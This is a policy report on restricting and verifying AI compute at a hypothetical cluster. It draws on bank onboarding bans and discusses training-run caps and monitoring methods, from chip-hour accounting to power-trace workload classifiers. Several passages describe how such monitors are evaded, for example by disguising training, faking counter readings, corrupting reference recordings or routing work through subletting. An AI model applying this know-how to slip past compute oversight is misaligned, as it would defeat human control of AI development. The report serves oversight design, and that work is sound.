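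An outside consultancy then looked for the causes. Nobody had told the engineers who were changing Starling's systems that the restriction existed. The internal auditors did not know about it until late 2022. Senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible for it, and some of the information they received covered how to reduce or remove the restriction rather than whether it was working. Breaches fell sharply once Starling introduced daily automated checks, which were fully running by the end of May 2023, but Starling first reported a month without a breach in April 2024, two and a half years after the restriction began.

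Monzo also had trouble determining the extent of its breaches. In February 2021, after reporting its first breach, it assured the FCA that it had found no systemic problems and had robust controls. More breaches followed, and in June it began a full review, which found others. Besides overlooking applications in progress, Monzo had accepted customers at addresses that the restriction classed as high-risk and customers using devices already linked to at least two other people. It also estimated that it may have taken on 34,262 high-risk customers because it had skipped some controls or applied them to the wrong information. That estimate may overlap with the count in the table, so adding the two could count some customers twice.

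A law firm that Monzo hired found that the bank had rushed the work, that key employees did not know about the restriction, and that Monzo should have asked the FCA what unclear terms meant instead of relying on its own reading. At CB Payments, engineers received incomplete instructions and did not have the latest version of the restriction. The company also overlooked some of the products that customers could use to reach its services. Repeated breaches went unnoticed for almost two years.

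A cluster operator should find some of this easier than a bank does, because large computing contracts are few enough for a person to read each one. Starling and Monzo open accounts by the thousand through an app, so one faulty rule can admit hundreds of customers before anyone checks. Online sign-up for small tenants carries much the same risk, and an operator that doesn't tell its engineers about the ban will probably repeat Starling's experience.

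### N26 and Kotak

BaFin ordered the cap on new customers at N26 in October 2021. BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) attributes the bank's poor management of IT and outsourcing risks to its substantial growth. RTÉ's *German online bank N26 says new customer limit lifted* instead links the cap to late reports of suspected money laundering. BaFin had dealt with the late reports through a separate order and a fine, but it expected slower growth to free up resources for anti-money-laundering controls too.

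N26 had been adding about 170,000 customers a month that year, according to Banking Dive, which cited the *Financial Times*, so the cap cut its growth by about 70%. BaFin also appointed a special commissioner to monitor the repairs and allowed the limits to change gradually as the bank improved. The cap rose to 60,000 in December 2023, Born2Invest reported, and ended on June 1, 2024. N26 (2024) said it had spent more than €100 million on compliance and infrastructure over the previous two years.

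A quota on new customers is easy for a supervisor to check, because it only has to count them, and easy to relax, because it only has to raise one number. But a quota does not control which customers are accepted. N26 could in principle have filled its monthly allowance with the riskiest applicants, unless another rule stopped it. The cap also did not end N26's compliance problems. BaFin later found further lapses, installed a second special monitor and restricted new business in the Netherlands, according to the Irish Examiner's *German regulator tightens oversights on N26 bank after compliance lapses*.

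India's ban on Kotak came after the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had tried for two years to get the bank to fix its IT. The RBI had found serious weaknesses in both 2022 and 2023, including in data security and the management of user access. Kotak submitted evidence that it was making the required fixes, but the RBI judged this evidence "inadequate, incorrect or not sustained." The RBI imposed the ban on April 24, 2024, effective immediately. Before the RBI would review the ban, Kotak had to commission an outside audit with the RBI's approval and fix whatever the auditors and the RBI's own inspectors found. The RBI's *Removal of Supervisory Restrictions* (2025) ended the ban on February 12, 2025, nearly ten months after it began.

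### Deliberate breaches and failed controls

The FCA treated the breaches at both Starling and Monzo as negligent or inadvertent. FinTech Futures' *Coinbase's CB Payments unit fined £3.5m by FCA* quotes a statement in which Coinbase said its subsidiary had "unintentionally" taken on the barred customers, who made up 0.34% of the total. The FCA's findings on CB Payments also concern a lack of skill, care and diligence.

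Neither bank had much financial reason to break the rules for any one customer, which supports this reading. Starling earned about £900,000 from the 49,183 customers it should have refused, or roughly £18 each, and the FCA identified no direct financial benefit to Monzo.

A cluster operator could have a very strong reason to break a ban deliberately. A new tenant renting 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each would pay about $175 million a year. The British cases are good evidence of how a ban fails through carelessness, but they probably understate how often an AI operator would be tempted to break one.

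Inspectors can look for signs that distinguish failed controls from a deliberate breach. Failed controls tend to let in many customers of all sizes through the same faulty route, and usually leave intact records of the mistake. A deliberate breach is more likely to involve one valuable tenant, a backdated contract, or an existing account that suddenly has different users. Prompt reporting also counts in the operator's favour. An operator that suspects its controls don't work and avoids finding out falls between the two, and a regulator should treat its conduct as closer to a deliberate breach.

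An operator with a faulty control needs to repair it, test it every day and review the customers it admitted. If the operator broke the ban on purpose, better software will not help much, and the regulator should consider suspending the facility. In both cases, the regulator should take away the profit from the breach. The FCA sets fines by first removing any financial benefit it can measure, then adding a penalty based partly on revenue. For Monzo's breaches of the restriction, the revenue calculation produced only £805,250. The FCA added £10 million because a penalty that small would not have deterred Monzo or other firms, then applied a 30% discount because Monzo had settled early.

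### Checking the ban at a cluster

Another reason the FCA gave for the extra £10 million was that it generally relies on firms to police their own restrictions, so without robust measures inside the firm, "breaches are likely to be undetected." A regulator with one large cluster to watch can check compliance more closely itself, starting with a frozen register of customers.

At noon on the start date, the operator would give the regulator a list of every existing customer, including resellers' clients above the size limit. Each entry would show the customer's legal name, owners, account numbers, contract date and usage ceiling. The regulator would keep its own copy of the file and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it was computed from. Inspectors should compare the list with older invoices and contracts straight away, because an operator could add a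 favoured newcomer just before the freeze.

From then on, inspectors would reconcile the register with three sets of records.

- **Capacity records** show which account used each accelerator and when. The invented facility has 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, and each one should belong to a registered customer, to the operator itself, or to idle time and repairs. If a million hours have no owner, about 1,400 accelerators ran all month for somebody the register doesn't explain.
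- **Billing records** show who paid. They can miss a tenant that pays in shares, receives free computing or settles its bill through another company.
- **Access records** show which accounts and devices connected to the machines. They identify login details, not the people or companies behind them.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates monitoring through billing and technical records as deployable now. He also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The same method would suit the ceilings on existing tenants. An alert at 90% of the ceiling would give the operator time to refuse more capacity before the tenant exceeded it.

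*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar audit, in which cloud companies would report each customer's total computing to the US government twice a year, with billing and usage records to support the figures. That is too slow for a temporary ban, because an operator might file only one report during a 180-day restriction. Starling's experience suggests that daily automatic checks by the operator, with inspectors reviewing the results each week, would work better.

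The hardest breach to detect is a new customer using an existing tenant's account. The account is on the register, the usual company pays the bill, and total use may stay below the ceiling. A tenant that once needed 10,000 accelerators and now needs 2,000 could pass the other 8,000 to someone else. New login locations or a sudden change in the type of work might reveal this, but both also have innocent explanations. The regulator would need the power to question the tenant, and the operator's contracts would have to forbid subletting.

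All of these records also come from the operator, which could falsify them together. Inspectors can compare the invoices with the operator's bank statements, and the capacity records with readings from electricity meters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect the configuration of cloud companies' systems as well as their customer records and usage logs. Inspecting the configuration would have been useful in the British cases, where much of the trouble came from software that did not apply the restriction properly.

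Test applications check the software directly. People working for the regulator would apply as new customers through the website, the sales team, a reseller and an affiliate of the operator, and would also try to reopen a closed account. The first tests should run before the ban starts, since inadequate testing at that stage was one of CB Payments' mistakes. A refusal shows only that the block worked on one route on one day, and the sales team may recognise a tester. These tests are much better at finding careless errors than secret deals, because a regulator can't easily pose as a famous AI developer that wants 20,000 accelerators.

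Finally, a named executive should sign a statement each month that the operator has admitted no new customers, listing the checks behind it and any breaches they found. This would make clear who is responsible, which Starling's managers could not agree on, and a false statement could carry its own penalty. But the statement could still be wrong if the executive doesn't know about a breach. Monzo's reassuring letter of February 2021 proved wrong within months, which is a good reason to have an outside auditor test a sample of the statements, as the RBI required Kotak's auditors to do with the bank's repairs.

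None of these checks covers a company that the operator turns away. That company can rent from another provider, or from several at once. Ansari considers coordination between providers the main difficulty with customer checks, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies share information through a common platform. For this ban, the operator could send the regulator a list of the large customers it has refused, so that other licensed facilities know to check them carefully.

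## Caps on the largest training run: what exactly is limited

The sample letter to the invented operator contains a training cap, which limits the largest training run a facility may carry out or take part in. Unlike a ban on new customers, the cap also binds existing tenants. The letter sets the limit at 5,000 of the site's 100,000 accelerators. A tenant that ran 5,000 accelerators continuously for the full 180 days could still train a large model.

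### Two ways to measure a run

Engineers can estimate the FLOP in a training run from the model or from the hardware. The model-based estimate is:

> training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

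The hardware estimate is:

> training FLOP ≈ chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose each accelerator at the invented facility has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. The whole site then performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The table shows how long different parts of the site would take to complete training runs of three sizes.

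| Accelerators in the run | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 58 days | 579 days | 16 years |

Under the sample letter, one tenant could reach about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. That is about three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

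Both formulas have inputs that an operator could dispute. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the model-based estimate should count only the active ones. Counting all of them could overstate the run's compute several times over. In the hardware estimate, peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Utilisation also varies, and at 50% the full site would reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days, almost a week sooner. An order could assume 50% unless the operator proves a lower figure, which would give the operator a reason to keep good records.

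The two estimates should roughly agree. If the hardware could have performed 10^26 operations and the finished model accounts for only 4 × 10^25, the rest may have gone to failed attempts or an undeclared second model. Getting trustworthy numbers for either formula is a separate problem for inspectors.

### Limits on operations, chips and single runs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* distinguishes FLOP, the total computation in a run, from FLOP per second, the speed of the machines. Total computation is a rough guide to what a model may be able to do, while speed indicates what a cluster could train. According to the paper, regulatory proposals often use the figures 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second. The invented facility's peak speed is exactly 10^20 FLOP per second, so it would attract scrutiny before it trained anything.

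A cap on total operations comes closest to limiting what the regulator is worried about. A tenant can't get around it by using fewer chips for longer, because the total is the same. But an inspector can't check the total in a single visit. Someone has to add up months of records and decide which jobs belong to the same training run.

A cap on chips used together is much easier to apply, since the operator's scheduling software assigns a number of chips to every job. However, a tenant can still reach a large total by running fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 accelerators, a tenant could reach 10^26 FLOP in 289 days, though a 180-day order would expire first. A temporary cap on chips therefore also roughly limits total operations, but each renewal raises that limit. If the regulator extended the sample letter's limit for another 180 days, a run on 5,000 accelerators could reach 6.2 × 10^25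 FLOP. The cap also allows more computation whenever the operator installs faster chips, unless the order converts every chip into a common unit.

A monthly cap limits all the training at the site. The hypothetical facility can perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days, so a cap of 10^25 would let training use a tenth of its capacity. The operator could not get around the cap by dividing a large run into small jobs, because the small jobs count too. However, a university's project would compete with an AI developer's for the same allowance, so the regulator would have to exempt small users or ration the allowance.

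The closest published proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would limit the share of an AI company's computing that goes to making its models more capable. The limit would cover training, experiments, data preparation, and any internal use of models for those purposes. In the paper's example, this work falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. In a blog post of the same name (2026), Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid burst of progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year.

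At the invented facility, 15% of capacity would come to 10.8 million accelerator-hours a month, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A percentage is a poor choice for a restriction because an operator that doubled its chips would double its allowance. A limit set as a fixed number would stay the same when the operator added chips.

The regulator could also veto only a single named run, which would be the least disruptive option for the other 199 tenants. Amodei's proposed power to block internal training would work this way. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports that power but expects contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them. The order would have to identify the run by its developer, its starting weights (the parameter values the run begins with) and its purpose, since a developer can easily rename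 a project. The regulator would also have to know about the run in advance, but this operator has been leaving jobs out of its reports.

For the invented facility, the cap on chips is the best first step because the operator can apply it the next day. If a formal order replaces the letter, it should also cap total operations, so that a renewal doesn't let the largest tenant train for another six months.

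### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets a developer finish a training run of any size but delays certain uses of the resulting model. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help build its successors. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier." Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

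Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a waiting period in a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not provide that much time.

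Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports similar results for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from wide distributions, and they rest on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A rule that covered only major new models would presumably cause less delay. In the simulation, the six-week pretraining delay gained only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

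The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same simulation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The simulation also describes a period of very fast, automated research, and there are no past cases to check it against. The reason for the small effect is more persuasive than the exact number of days. If last month's model is nearly as good as this month's, losing the new one for 60 days can't slow a developer down much.

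A waiting period also needs a clearly defined start. Developers save many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often don't know in advance which one they will use. The forum user annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests starting the period when the developer files a hash of a checkpoint with an auditor. Until the period ends, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

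Under this plan, a developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. Annawang argues that banning further training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and that better training methods would pile up unused in the meantime. AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the 60 days later, only when the public gets the model. Patel argues that a developer that doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build its successor.

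In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on AI R&D compute to be about as good as a delay in deployment for slowing research, or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, since the cap slows research immediately and the delay has more lasting benefits.

For a facility licence, the cap is clearly better than a waiting period. A waiting period forbids a kind of inference, and the operator of the invented facility can see that a tenant is running a model, but not whether the model is answering customers or designing its successor. A government that wants a waiting period should impose it on the developer. It would still need reliable records of computing use, as Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden research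 on unmonitored chips.

### What counts as one run

A modern model is the product of many training jobs. After pretraining, the developer may fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A cap that covered only pretraining would not limit these later stages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

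An order therefore needs its own definition of a run. One version, with illustrative numbers, might read:

A training run is all computation that sets or changes the weights of one model, and all computation that produces data, attempts or scores for that purpose. A model's total computation includes that of every model it was built from. No run at this facility may raise a model's total above 10^25 FLOP. A tenant may adapt a model that was already above that limit on the start date if all computation added after that date stays below 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

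The first sentence covers all the computation used in reinforcement learning. A model may make thousands of attempts at a problem before training changes any weights, and on the chips those attempts look like inference. If the order counted only the computation for weight updates, it could leave out a large part of the total.

The same sentence covers synthetic data, meaning text or other material that one model produces to train another. Customer conversations are harder because a tenant may run a chatbot for a year and then decide to train on the transcripts, although it generated them for another purpose. Dean and Larsen handle this by separately reporting the part of customer service that feeds back into training. The invented regulator could leave such transcripts out of the total but require tenants to declare when they reuse them.

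Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is hard to account for in any count of operations because the small model can acquire abilities that would have taken far more computation to develop from scratch. Adding the larger model's entire training to the total would put almost every distilled model over the cap, including harmless ones that run on a phone. The definition above includes only the computation used to produce the larger model's answers and train the smaller one. That understates what the smaller model may be able to do, so the regulator could separately require approval before anyone distils a model above the cap.

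A training run that starts from existing weights should inherit the compute used to produce them. Otherwise, a tenant could train a model to just under 10^25 FLOP, call it finished, and start a "new" run from the same weights. If a developer trains several models separately and then merges them, the merged model's total should be the sum of theirs. A model should also keep its total when it moves between facilities.

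Strict inheritance would create a problem for people who adapt existing models. Some open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune one of them on medical records would be over the cap before it began. The last sentence of the definition allows the hospital some additional compute. With 50 accelerators, it would take about four years to use up this allowance, whereas a tenant with 5,000 would take two weeks.

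The US government faced much the same drafting problem with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. It did not control open-weight models. It covered a closed model built on an open one only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

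Suppose the open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The company could add almost 10^26 more, which is 29 days of work for the entire invented facility, before its own work made up a quarter of the total. This test was defensible in an export rule, because foreign buyers could already download the open model and the government cared about what the company had added. In a training cap it would leave a serious gap, since the largest starting models would come with the largest allowances. A restriction should use a fixed allowance, as the definition above does, or whichever of the two tests gives the lower limit.

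The percentage test also makes the fixed number redundant for any model above the rule's general threshold, because a quarter of any total above 10^26 is more than 2.5 × 10^25. Drafters should try a few examples before they publish such a rule.

Measuring additions against the original open model was sensible, though. If each round of training were compared with the previous version, a developer could stay just under 25% four times in a row and still reach three times the original total.

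### More capability from each operation

The main objection to a cap in FLOP is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, so a run that stays under a fixed cap can produce a more capable model every year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training small models with the methods and public data of different years and comparing them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in computing, and better model designs and training methods a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, a run in 2025 achieved what would have taken about 44 times as much computing in 2019, so efficiency nearly doubled every year.

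Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. Gains at the frontier may be greater. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help little in small runs and much more in large ones. This partly helps a regulator, because a cap that keeps runs small also denies developers some of the benefit of those techniques.

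Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has accelerated. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

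A regulator would want to know how much of this jump came from larger runs, which a cap would have stopped, and how much came from better methods, which could have continued under one. The loss figures alone can't separate the two. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity it had not been able to use before. If that is right, a cap would have prevented part of the jump, and the steep new trend may not last. Gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is definitely true.

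Some researchers would rather limit loss than FLOP. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who calls loss "directionally much better than just compute" because efficiency gains matter so much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's suggestion that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

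Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's response, adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Using loss in a facility licence also raises a practical objection, because an operator can't measure the loss of a tenant's model without access to the model. The operator does already have records of how many chips the tenant used and for how long.

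Defenders of FLOP caps reply that a regulator can lower them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends regular reviews by an expert panel. The panel could give successive models a broad set of tests and lower the cap whenever a model matched the previous best with less computation. In the EU, the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold quickly because doing so doesn't require a full new law.

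The efficiency objection is also much weaker against a temporary restriction than against a permanent rule. If efficiency doubles every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP at the end of a 180-day order can achieve what would have taken about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Even if efficiency rose tenfold in a year, the figure would be about 3 × 10^25. The regulator could set the initial cap low enough to allow for this and reset it at each renewal.

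Capability tests can cover some of what the count of operations misses. The order could stop a run at 10^25 FLOP and allow it to continue only after outside testers had examined the checkpoint. Tests would also be useful for distilled models and for models with a lot of reinforcement learning, where FLOP is a poor guide. But the paper warns that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for, and for that reason it keeps the computing threshold as the main trigger. The operator can't hand over a tenant's model for testing, so the order would have to bind the tenant.

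Lowering a cap during a restriction may be unfair to a tenant whose current run was lawful when it started. But if the regulator lets every existing run finish, tenants will rush to start large ones before each review. A better rule would stop the run at the new limit but let the tenant keep its latest checkpoint and resume from it if the tenant passes the tests or the restriction ends.

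## Checking that a facility stays under a training cap

An operator can show that it obeyed a training cap by showing either that its chips could not carry out a larger run or that they could but did not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors rule out the facilities that can't support a large run and then check what the others did. The invented facility, with 100,000 accelerators, clearly can support one, so inspectors must either remove that ability from part of the site or find out how the operator uses it.

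*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes checks that detect forbidden work while it runs from audits that reveal a false declaration afterwards. The whole site could reach 10^25 FLOP in three days, so a month-end audit would come too late to stop such a run.

### Chips that cannot do a large run

Chips training a model together must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections they have computed for its parameters. If each correction takes two bytes, a model with 1 trillion parameters produces about 2 terabytes of them at each step, while a long answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart would exploit this difference by dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Each pod would have fast internal links but an outside link fast enough only for text. Tenants could use a pod for inference, but they could not efficiently combine it with other pods for a large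 training run.

A single pod at the invented facility could perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 180 days, less than a tenth of a 10^25 FLOP cap. Inspectors would have to examine the cabling and trust the network equipment that enforces the limit, but they wouldn't need access to any tenant's code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that taps and records a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the design is still schematic.

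Pods would not suit the whole site, because the sample letter allows training on up to 5,000 accelerators and pods of 128 would block most of that work. They also leave a gap in reinforcement learning, because a model's attempts at a task count towards the run but are often text, which a slow link can carry. The bigger long-term problem is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If 13 pods could work together efficiently, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of distributed training to force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres.

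Another option is to build the limit into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes tamper-proof caps on the number of operations a chip will perform, and fixed sets of chips that can't join larger clusters. Ansari found no working prototype of a chip that counts its own operations securely. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before such chips are common, so a 180-day restriction imposed now couldn't rely on them.

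If no method gives enough assurance, the regulator can have chips switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this and have inspectors or approved equipment confirm that the chips stay off. That could be reasonable for one hall of the invented facility, but doing it across the whole site would amount to suspension.

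### Accounting for chip-hours

Checking the rest of the site requires evidence of what the chips did. Compute accounting matches a facility's available chip-hours to declared jobs to check that no large job is missing. If the declared jobs use up nearly all the hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

Accounting for "nearly all" accelerator-hours is a demanding standard at a large site. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million accelerator-hours at 40% utilisation. The invented facility has 432 million accelerator-hours in 180 days, so the operator must explain more than 98% of them before inspectors can rule out even one run of that size.

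Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways to do the accounting. The simplest uses electricity meters to count the hours when chips were active, then compares them with this estimate:

> hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Inspectors should assume high utilisation, meaning that jobs use a large share of the chips' peak performance. Otherwise an operator that worked more efficiently than expected would have spare hours for undeclared training. But a high assumption makes honest operators look suspicious. If inspectors assume 50% and the operator achieved 40%, its declared work explains only 80% of the hours. The unexplained 20% is enough for 12 runs of 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues note that real utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware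 and the software.

Inspectors could instead estimate the total number of operations from power readings, or check whether the pattern of power use fits each declared job. All three methods require sealed meters that the operator can't alter. They also depend on the operator declaring its jobs truthfully, because it could account for any number of hours by inventing jobs.

### Re-running part of a job

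Inspectors can test a declaration by running part of the job again. The operator or tenant provides the code, the data and two checkpoints, and inspectors check whether training from the earlier checkpoint produces something close to the later one. An exact match is unlikely, because differences in the order of the arithmetic change the result slightly. The test takes fairly little compute, since a cluster of 1,000 accelerators could repeat 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run in about three days.

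The harder problem is finding a cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side provide and secure the chips while the inspected side supervises their use and controls what information leaves. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order" for rival states. It would be easier for a domestic regulator, which could make access a condition of the licence. But a tenant would still have to expose its most valuable code and data.

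Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might be able to fake results it never computed, and they list tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a second, undeclared job, so inspectors would also need measurements from the chips or their power supply.

### Measurements from individual chips

Workload classification means inferring from measurements whether chips are training a model, serving one or doing something else. In April 2026 Ansari pointed out that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberately disguised workloads. Several researchers have since done so.

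In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used counters built into Nvidia chips to record nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of GPU. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training samples. The counters reveal nothing about a model's weights or data, so tenants would give up little privacy.

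Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the classifier. They designed the hardest disguises using knowledge of how the classifier worked. The classifier detected 43% to 87% of the training hidden this way when it had been given no examples of the particular disguise, and all of it once it had. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that ran on several GPUs, partly because such jobs create distinctive traffic between chips. The multi-GPU result is more relevant to a training cap, although the largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, not thousands.

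A tenant normally can't alter the counter readings that the operator collects, so the operator could start using this method on its tenants now. But an operator that is hiding jobs can send inspectors false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that defending against this requires tamper-resistant counters, signed data and protected monitoring software. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and they point out that engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture.

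An external probe does not rely on the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models new to the classifier.

They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. In each test, the classifier had examples of the other three disguises but not the one being tested. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Gargiulo and Kulp raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for a brief dip in power when a model updates its weights.

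Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of forbidden training, including disguised training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

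The weak point is the reference recording. If the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording and regularly test the monitor with training runs they know about. Inspectors also need recordings from several days, because with a short reference from one session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson tested one chip running one small model, whereas the reference at the invented facility would have to cover everything that 200 tenants do, from chatbots to drug simulations.

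Kimpson also tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One, trained on disguised examples, detected all three runs of one kind of hidden training but also classified every sample of ordinary prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt processing but missed one of the hidden runs entirely. Results from one laboratory may therefore not carry over to another, even on the same type of chip.

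### Detecting training at the electricity meter

Fitting and guarding a probe on each of 100,000 accelerators would be a huge job. A few meters on the power supply to each hall would be much more practical, though each meter would record only the combined power of thousands of chips.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular power cycle of a large training run. About once a second, the chips compute together at high power, then exchange gradients at about 30% lower power. Power use during inference is less regular because servers constantly add and drop requests.

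The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency can lose it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It analyses five minutes of power readings at a time:

1. It divides the readings into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds.
2. For each segment, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength in that segment.
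3. It finds the best path from segment to segment, rewarding strong frequencies and penalising jumps between them.
4. It raises an alarm if the path's score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed.

The score is:

> score = (total strength along the path − total penalty for jumps) ÷ number of segments

When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the tracker detected at least 96% of them at this 1% false-alarm rate, within four percentage points of the best possible test. When the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles a second, the tracker still detected every run, while a fixed-frequency test detected 23%.

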